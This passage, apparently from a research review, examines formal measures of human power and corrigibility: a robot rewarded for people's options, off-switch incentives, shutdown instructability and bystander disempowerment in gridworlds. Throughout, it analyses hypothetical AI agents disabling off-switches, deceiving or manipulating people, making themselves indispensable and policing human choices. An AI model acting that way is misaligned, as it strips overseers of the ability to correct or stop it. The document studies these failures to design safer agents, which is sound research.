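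Heitzig and Potham admit that the robot might also gain power without aiming to. If it does research and tells people what it finds, it may be the only one that understands some of the results, so its own power may grow more than theirs. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem when people's power grows too. It could become one later, because people would find it harder to check or resist a robot much more powerful than they are.

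Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to manage what people believe. It might give people false beliefs about one another when they would achieve less by predicting each other's behaviour correctly. For example, two people might each contribute to a shared project only because the robot told each of them that the other already had. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between people's beliefs and its own model of how people behave. This would discourage lies about other people but not lies about the robot itself.

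A robot that cares about a person's future power will also withhold things she could use to harm herself, unless it thinks she probably won't. This may be good judgement, but it means the robot decides which tools she gets.

### When an AI's power comes at a person's expense

Whether this is dangerous depends partly on whether people lose power when the robot gains it. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured this in a simulated maze of 31 cells, using a version of Turner and colleagues' POWER for two agents, one representing a human and the other an AI.

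They drew many pairs of unrelated reward functions, one for each agent. For each pair, the human agent first learned its best policy in a world without a trained AI. They then froze that policy and trained the AI against it, to represent an AI that learns far faster than people do. They calculated each agent's POWER for every combination of positions in the maze and measured the correlation between the two. A correlation of 1 would mean that positions good for one agent were equally good for the other, and −1 would mean that their interests were directly opposed.

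| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals were unrelated. Blocking made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents, because both lost POWER when they stood side by side and so shared an interest in keeping apart. It made the conflict worse for far-sighted agents. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human's POWER was low there. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly once the discount rate rose above about 0.9.

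The design of the experiment explains some of the conflict. The human can't adapt to the AI, and each reward function gives a separate random value to every combination of positions. So when the AI moves, it changes the human's rewards even if it blocks nothing. Harris and simonsdsuo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples and call for a more systematic study. They have shown that unrelated goals can lead to competition for positions, but not how often this happens.

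An agent that protects people's options has goals related to theirs, so the case of identical goals also matters. In that case, the two agents had the same POWER in every position. In a three-by-three grid from the same series of experiments, again with identical goals, the human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre than when they swapped places. If an AI shares your goals and is better at pursuing them, you can gain by letting it have the better position.

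This supports Heitzig and Potham's suggestion that a robot's power need not be a problem, but whether it is depends on how much the agents' goals overlap. On the same grid, the correlation stayed negative until the agents had identical goals in about a fifth of cases. A robot rewarded for the technician's measured options shares her interests only as far as the measure includes them. If the measure leaves out her privacy, for example, the robot can gain power by putting cameras everywhere without changing its measure of her power.

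### Making control count for more

One remedy is to count control over the robot as one of the technician's options. Heitzig and Potham already do this, but each button adds only one bit, which isn't enough to make the robot preserve the destroy button.

Designers could give control more weight. In the paper's example with x = 90, y = 100 and γ = 0.99, suppose the robot expects no pauses and a 5% chance of destruction in every period. By an extension of the paper's approximation, the robot would leave the destroy button working only if the button were worth at least about 54 bits, equivalent to a free choice among about 18 quadrillion outcomes.

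A large weight also gives the robot more to gain by talking the technician out of pressing the button, because she has those 54 bits only until she presses it. The robot does best if the button works and nobody ever uses it. It might achieve this by being helpful, but it could also make her afraid of what would happen without the robot.

### Planning for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest another remedy in Appendix D. The designers add to the robot's model a fixed chance that the robot will stop working in any period, temporarily or permanently. The robot can't change this chance, so it has to plan for a future in which people manage without it.

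Heitzig and Potham don't work out how this would affect the buttons, but the made-up example with 12, 8 and 4 outcomes gives some idea. When the technician could press the switch in every period, the robot disabled it if q was above 0.6%. If the robot also expects a 5% chance of permanent failure in each period, the threshold rises to 3.7%, because the robot then expects to provide less help in future and so has less to protect.

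The robot can also reduce how much the technician loses without it. If it teaches her enough to reach 7 outcomes on her own instead of 4, the threshold rises from 0.37 to about 0.82, assuming she has a single chance to press the switch and very many periods follow. If she could reach as many outcomes without the robot as with it, the robot would never gain by disabling the switch. Teaching her might be the most attractive part of this remedy, since it also leaves her better off if the robot does fail.

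The appendix also describes a stronger version, in which the robot assumes that it might become permanently corrupted and start minimising people's power. This assumption should give the robot a reason to keep a destroy button within people's reach and to avoid gathering resources that it could use against them if it became corrupted.

Neither version guarantees that the robot will accept shutdown. The designers have to choose the rates, and high rates will make the robot less helpful, because it will avoid giving people help they might come to rely on. If the assumed risk of corruption is high enough, the robot may do best by destroying itself at once.

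### Ranking the switch above everything else

In all these versions, enough later options can still outweigh leaving the off-switch alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* prevents this by ranking the agent's aims, with the task last. The higher-ranked aims are to wait for a person's approval, leave the off-switch as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, tell the truth and avoid large side effects. If the task were to increase people's options, the robot would do so only in ways that left the switch alone, whatever the value of q.

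Designers enforce this ranking with weights. The agent scores 1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it, so waiting is worth 2α₁ more, where α₁ is the weight on deference. By acting alone, it could gain at most 2α₃ from the truthfulness score, α₄ from the side-effects score and 2Bα₅ from a task whose value lies between −B and B. The designers therefore choose weights that satisfy

$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

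The paper proves that, under similar conditions on the other weights, the agent's best policy in a one-round game is always to wait for approval, keep the switch working and tell the truth.

The guarantee for many rounds is much narrower. A far-sighted agent might break a rule now to collect more reward later, including more reward for deference. The theorem excludes this by assuming that the margin protecting each rule is larger than

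$$\frac{2\gamma B_{\max}}{1-\gamma},$$

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus Bα₅. The margin protecting the rule on side effects is at most α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest safety weight, B_max is more than four times as large. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, which means a discount rate below 1/9. An agent like that values a reward one step away at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it would hardly plan at all.

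The theorem also gives an upper bound on how often the agent breaks a rule if it has learned its values imperfectly, but this bound grows very quickly with the number of rounds. At a discount rate of 0.1, it includes a factor of 11,111 for five rounds and more than a billion for ten, so it is of little use for a long task unless the errors in the learned values are tiny.

The main drawback of this design in practice is that a person has to approve every action. The guarantee also applies only while the agent keeps these values. The paper proves that no program can decide, for every agent that someone might have tampered with, whether it will ever break the rules, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

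### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Leaving the switch alone is also not enough if the person doesn't know when to use it. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a stronger property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person asks it to, including in situations where she would not normally ask.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks whenever, given what she knows, shutting down would be better for her than letting the agent continue.
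- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would not, on average, leave her worse off than some neutral level.

An agent with all three properties provably leaves the person no worse off than that neutral level on average. The agent has to ensure vigilance, so it can't avoid shutdown by deceiving her or hiding what it is doing.

An agent rewarded for people's options is especially likely to make itself indispensable, a problem that caution addresses. Even an obedient agent can avoid shutdown this way. If it runs the electricity network and nobody else can, a well-informed person won't ask it to stop. The more people rely on the agent's help, the more options they would lose without it, so its score may be highest when they rely on it completely.

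An agent can seek power even if it satisfies non-obstruction, the requirement that switching an AI on should not leave people less able to reach their goals. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's goals and behaviour that preserves her vigilance. This equivalence doesn't include caution, so a non-obstructive agent can still make itself indispensable.

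They also show why it isn't enough for an agent to shut down when it ought to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what she really wants, and then does the opposite of what she said. It shuts down in exactly the right cases, but if she comes to care only about being obeyed, it fails her every time. A robot that disables its off switch and relies on its own judgement about when to stop has the same weakness.

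Shutdown instructability doesn't prevent an agent from gaining power in other ways. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. That person is still better off letting the agent continue than shutting it down, so even if she is vigilant, she has no reason to stop it.

The definitions of vigilance and caution also depend on what is actually good for the person. If designers could write that down, they could have the agent pursue it and would have much less need for an off-switch. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the definitions as targets for other methods to meet. AI advisers that debate a plan might help with vigilance, and penalties for side effects might help with caution. None of these methods comes close to guaranteeing that a person will always notice when she should switch an agent off, which the theorem requires.

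### Corrigibility as the only goal

Ram Potham, who also worked on the human power metric, and the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed in 2025 that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal. Harms describes an agent that sees itself as a flawed tool and tries to help the person in charge find and fix its flaws. It obeys orders, records its reasoning, asks about its plans when that person would want it to, and shuts down on request.

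Such an agent protects one option, the person's ability to correct it. A later loss of other options can't outweigh that ability, because those options aren't part of the agent's goal. This removes the conflict in the switch example, as long as the goal is to remain correctable now. If the agent tried to maximise how much people could correct it over the whole future, it might resist shutdown to stay available for correction.

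No theorem supports the proposal. Harms tried to write the goal as a formula, roughly the person's empowerment multiplied by how little the agent changes the world, but concluded that the formula was close but wrong. He expects developers could instead train an agent on examples of the behaviour they want. It is uncertain whether the agent would still behave this way in unfamiliar situations.

The drawback of pure corrigibility is that the outcome depends on who gives the orders. Heitzig and Potham's robot has a reason to refuse an order that would destroy people's options, while a purely corrigible agent might warn the person, ask whether she is sure and then carry out the order. If the result is irreversible, her ability to correct the agent afterwards is little help. Harms acknowledges that the strategy is doomed unless the person in charge is benevolent and can resist being corrupted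 by power.

### Changing the goal so that the agent accepts updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes keeping the agent's goal and changing how the agent is rewarded. The method covers any change to the goal, including shutdown, which the paper treats as giving the agent a new goal of stopping immediately.

The designers first let the agent reject updates without penalty, so it has no reason to sacrifice anything to avoid them in another way, such as by unplugging the off-switch. They then reward each action immediately with its predicted value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent had rejected all updates. The agent gets this reward whether or not it rejects them, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It optimizes only for this immediate reward.

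Suppose a task gives a reward of 10, unplugging the switch first subtracts 1, and the person will ask the agent to stop. With a bonus of 0.1, the rewards are as follows.

| What the agent does | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Starts the task and ignores the request | 10 | 10 |
| Starts the task and accepts the request | 0 | 10.1 |
| Unplugs the switch and would ignore a request | 9 | 9 |
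| Unplugs the switch and would accept a request | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent ignores the request under the original goal, but under the transformed goal it does best to start the task and stop when asked. Hudson proves that the transformed goal leads to the same actions as the original, apart from accepting updates, and reports that agents learned to behave this way in two gridworld experiments.

The method depends on accurate predictions and a few other conditions. One is that avoiding updates in any other way must carry some penalty for the agent. If unplugging the switch carried no penalty, the agent would earn the same reward whether it unplugged the switch or left it alone. Hudson also notes that the transformation doesn't ensure that the agent is vigilant or cautious, so the original goal would have to do that.

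The full guarantee covers only goals whose rewards don't depend on what goal the agent has. A reward for human power appears to fail this condition, because what the technician can attain depends on what the robot will do next, which depends on the robot's goal. Hudson says the method still removes the incentive to resist updates as a means to something else, but doesn't remove any value the original goal places directly on avoiding updates.

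Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only resistance to updates. The transformed robot gathers as many spare parts and as much computing power as the original would, because it chooses its other actions the same way. It also chooses those actions as if it would never accept an update, so it has no reason to teach the technician how to manage after she switches it off.

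## Whose options count when people's options conflict

The robot has served a single technician so far, but most workplaces have several people, and what helps one may hurt another. Suppose two teams share a meeting room, and either could use it at ten o'clock, but not both. If the robot books the room for one team, it adds to that team's options and subtracts from the other's. Whether people's options have grown overall depends on how much each team counts. Similarly, "humanity's options" are a single quantity only once someone decides how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

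### Helping one person at another's expense

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that serves one user while a second person, the bystander, shares the space. In one example, a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. It may not intend to obstruct the other staff, but its objective doesn't account for their lost flexibility.

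They measure people's options by effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about later states. If J_B(π) is the bystander's total over time when the assistant follows policy π, the bystander's disempowerment is

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi).$$

Here π_ref is the policy of a reference assistant, which acts at random in the experiments. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero.

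Their theorem concerns actions that raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's by at least δ. Suppose the trained assistant takes such actions more often than the reference assistant does, by a discounted total of η. The bystander then loses at least ηδ. If everything else the assistant does restores less than that, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, because the theorem assumes a limit on the bystander's gains and then subtracts the loss. It does make clear that the opportunity to harm a bystander is not enough, because the assistant also has to take it, which depends on its objective.

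To test this, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts of walls and boxes on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four levels of ability. The user and the bystander each walked to a goal square, which moved once they reached it. In each layout, the researchers trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

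| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a large difference for the two stronger assistants but no significant difference for the two weaker ones. More ability did not always lead to worse results. Yang and colleagues suggest that an empowerment-maximising assistant able to move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing the bystander.

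The power to freeze the bystander had opposite effects under the two objectives. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removes. The other assistant estimates the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander who moves at random, so it already allows for those movements and has less reason to stop them. If so, the low rate of 27% is partly due to how the assistant estimates empowerment. An assistant whose estimate rose when the bystander became predictable might well freeze people too.

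Some of the losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box where it was because the user's goal never appeared there. The formula records a loss because it compares the assistant with one that moves boxes at random, which would sometimes have freed the bystander. Compared with an assistant that did nothing, there would be no loss. Whether failing to help someone counts as disempowering them therefore depends on the baseline.

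These rates don't show how common the problem is in ordinary places. The program that generated the layouts put boxes next to the user's starting square so that the user might need help. The 25 squares also left little room for three agents to avoid one another. But the experiment shows that an assistant can take options from people even when it isn't rewarded for doing so.

The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on a separate set of 110 layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Over all 106, the bystander earned significantly more reward and the user significantly less. The researchers point out that there is no settled way to decide how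 much weight each person should get. The assistant also needs to know what every bystander can do, which may be unrealistic in a crowd.

A plain sum also ignores how power is distributed. If one plan leaves two people with 3 bits each and another leaves them with 7 and 0, the second plan has the higher sum.

### A formula that favours the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that avoids this. If I_h is the power of person h in bits, the power of the whole group is

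$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Each person's term works like a shortfall that the robot tries to keep small. With the parameter ξ set to 1, the shortfall is 1 for someone with no choice, 1/2 for someone with 1 bit, 1/4 for 2 bits and 1/8 for 3. In the example above, the equal plan has a total shortfall of 1/4 and the unequal plan has a total slightly above 1, so the robot chooses the equal plan.

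They derive this form from a list of conditions. For instance, names must not matter, and moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one must count as an improvement. Adding an all-powerful person to the group must also leave P unchanged, so that the robot focuses on people who lack power. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 version, when ξ = 1, a robot that takes one option from a person who has many must make up for it by giving at least two to someone equally powerful, or at least five to someone with twice as many options.

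A person's last choice gets special protection. Suppose one person falls from 1 bit to 0 while k others, who also have 1 bit each, gain as much as you like. The total shortfall is (k + 1)2^(−ξ) before the change and more than 1 afterwards, because the person with no choice contributes 1 alone. The loss therefore outweighs any gain to the others if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1.$$

With ξ = 1, the limit is one other person. With ξ = 10, it is 1,023.

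### What this means for a dissenter

Suppose 101 farmers can each use their land in two ways. A dam would give 100 of them more uses but flood the last farmer's land, leaving that farmer, who objects, with no choice. With ξ = 10, the robot refuses to build the dam however much the others would gain. With ξ = 1, the value Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose, it builds the dam if each of the others gains more than about 0.015 bits. Setting ξ to 1 therefore gives a person very little protection when many others would gain, though it does protect them when only one neighbour would.

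The dissenter is safer when the others are already powerful, because they have little shortfall left to remove. If each of them starts with 10 bits, then even at ξ = 1 no gain to 512 others can outweigh the dissenter's fall from 1 bit to 0. The dissenter is least protected when others have no choice at all, because a single person's rise from 0 bits to more than 1 outweighs that same fall.

Heitzig and Potham admit that this much aversion to inequality might seem extreme. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each person should decide some matters whatever others want. But a right usually protects a particular kind of choice, such as whom to marry, while the formula protects whatever two options a person has left, even if the choice between them is as trivial as which brand of soap to buy.

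It also makes the protection depend on the number of people. Protecting each person's last choice against more than eight billion others with 1 bit each would require a ξ of about 33. The robot would then prefer raising one person from 1 bit to 2 to raising eight billion people from 2 bits to 3. As ξ grows, the robot gives almost all the weight to whoever has the least power.

Strictness has some merit in the dam case. The robot can still build the dam if it first finds the last farmer other land with two possible uses, so a high ξ gives it a reason to look for plans that leave everyone with a choice. The objection is stronger when no such plan exists, or when finding one would take years and the other farmers can't wait that long.

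### Counting options and valuing them

The soap example raises a question that economists had debated before anyone applied it to AI. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked how to rank menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three conditions:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
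- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, does not change how they rank.

They proved that the only ranking that meets all three is a count of the options.

Small menus illustrate the proof. "Only ham" and "only the wedding" offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice. Adding "stay at home" to both keeps them equal. "Only stay at home" also equals "only cheese", and adding ham to both keeps them equal. So a choice between the wedding and staying at home offers as much freedom as a choice between ham and cheese. If a third sandwich is added, the choice among sandwiches offers more freedom than the choice between the wedding and staying at home.

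Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result to the condition on single options, which rules out differences in quality. He weakens the other two conditions until they are hard to dispute: adding an option never reduces freedom, and adding the same new option to two menus never reverses their ranking. All rankings that meet the three conditions still count options, though some ignore options beyond a certain number.

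In *Freedom of Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1987) distinguished the value of freedom in itself from its usefulness for other ends. Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the value of freedom in itself. Instead of counting options, Sen argues that freedom depends on what people value and have reason to value. One way to apply this is to consider every preference a person might turn out to have. One menu then offers at least as much freedom as another if, under each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other menu's best option. Sen uses a stricter version, which relies only on the comparisons between single options that all the preferences agree on.

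This approach can leave many menus unranked, but it explains when counting options makes sense, which is roughly when we know nothing about what people want. If we know exactly what a person wants, only her best option matters. If she might have any preference at all, we can be sure that one menu is at least as good as another only if it contains every option in the other. Foster shows that when neither menu contains the other, one natural way to rank them is to count their options.

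Heitzig and Potham start from nearly that position. Their condition that goals count alike has the same effect as Pattanaik and Xu's condition on single options. When several people are involved, it also affects who counts as badly off. Someone who can choose only between two good careers has less measured power than someone who can choose only among eight sandwiches, so the person choosing a career counts as worse off and the formula favours them.

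Measures that ignore people's goals can miss a loss of power entirely, for the same reason that they overrate the encrypting machine. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* considers a person whose controls someone has rewired so that every choice brings about the wrong outcome. An observer can still learn as much about her goals from the results, but she achieves none of them. Her actions also carry as much information as before, so if an assistant did this to a bystander, Yang and colleagues' measure might not show any disempowerment.

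Weighting options by their value would avoid these mistakes, but someone has to choose the weights, and people disagree about them. Philosophers also disagree about the conditions such a measure should meet. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* lists five plausible conditions and shows by a counterexample that they can't all hold at once. Two of them are that more options never reduce freedom and that an option everyone would rank last adds no freedom.

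### Options to harm other people

Some options are valuable to one person because they take options away from another. Suppose a key would let a worker lock her colleague in a storeroom. Each has 3 bits now. The key would raise the worker to 4 bits, but if she used it, her colleague would have none. With ξ = 1, having the key reduces her shortfall by 1/16, while locking him in would increase his by 7/8. If the robot considers only the period after she decides whether to use the key, it gives her the key when the chance that she uses it is below 1 in 14, or about 7%.

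So a robot using the formula can withhold dangerous options without a list of forbidden acts. Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to be even more reluctant to give people the means to harm others than the means to harm themselves. But the robot doesn't judge whether this particular worker has a grudge. It estimates the chance of harm by averaging over all the goals she might have. It will therefore withhold things from harmless people if its list of goals contains many cruel ones, and it may arm someone whose malice is obvious to everyone else if the list contains few.

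A person can also dominate others without harming them. If one worker held the keys to every door and the robot predicted that she would never lock anyone in, her colleagues' measured power would not fall, even though they would depend on her goodwill. Heitzig and Potham say they have not studied people's ability to affect one another's power.

### A majority that wants to bind itself

Suppose a town votes to make a nearby forest a permanent reserve. No resident can build there afterwards, so everyone has fewer ways to use the land, including those who voted in favour. A robot that tries to keep the number of options high has a reason to delay or prevent the decision. But the ability to make a permanent decision is also an option, and the robot would take it away by intervening.

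The majority gives up options it doesn't want, while the minority loses options against its will. The formula counts both losses the same way, though the difference matters a great deal to the residents. Heitzig and Potham mention that designers could also count what groups can attain together. The reserve would then count as something the town can achieve, but it might still be only one goal against all the others it rules out.

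Binding decisions can also protect options. If two towns destroy the weapons they had aimed at each other, each loses the option to attack but keeps everything an attack would have destroyed. The robot might support that agreement and oppose the reserve, even if the same majority supported both.

### People who are not yet born

A permanent decision also binds future people, who had no vote. Since nobody knows what they will want, keeping options open for them seems reasonable. Heitzig and Potham's robot counts people's power in later periods, but by an amount that depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99 a year, a shortfall in power a century from now counts for 37% as much as the same shortfall today, and one 500 years from now counts for less than 1%.

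The formula handles changes in the number of people less well. Everyone who is not all-powerful adds a shortfall, so each birth lowers P, even if the child will have as much power as anyone else. If ten people have 3 bits each, P is about −0.32 at ξ = 1, and an eleventh person with 3 bits lowers it to −0.46. A robot that could influence how many children people have would have a reason to discourage people from having them.

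Deaths pose a worse problem than births because, if the sum includes only the living, P rises whenever someone dies. Designers could keep the dead in the sum with a power of zero, which gives the robot a strong reason to keep people alive. If they did the same for everyone who might be born, the robot would have a reason to bring as many of those people into existence as possible. Using the average shortfall would remove the penalty on births, but if the average left out the dead, it would improve when the least powerful person died. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach is likely to run into problems of population ethics, as welfare economics does.

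### Policing people to keep options open

People often destroy their own options and other people's, so an agent that protects options has a reason to control what people do. For example, if 1,000 people have the same eight options, and one of those options occasionally leaves somebody else with no choice, the agent could take that option away from everyone.

With ξ = 1, the ban adds about 18 to the total shortfall, and each person it saves from losing everything reduces the total by 7/8, so the robot imposes the ban only if it saves at least 21 people. With ξ = 3, the ban adds about 0.96 and each person saved reduces the total by about 0.998, so saving one person is enough. The high ξ that protects a dissenter from the majority therefore also makes the robot more likely to restrict everyone for the sake of a few. Societies sometimes accept such restrictions, like speed limits, but they have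 ways to contest and repeal them.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a more modest role for their metric. The robot would help its user, but take an action only if it expects long-term human power to be at least as high afterwards as if power stayed at its present level forever. This limits what a user can ask for, but the robot might still police people's choices, because the comparison is with the present. If the town is about to vote to give up options, standing aside may fail the test, which gives the robot the same incentive to interfere as the agents that took the sushi off the belt.

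Designers could instead compare each action's effects with what would happen if the robot did nothing. The robot would then have no duty to stop the vote, but also none to stop a worker from using a key she already had to lock her colleague in the storeroom.
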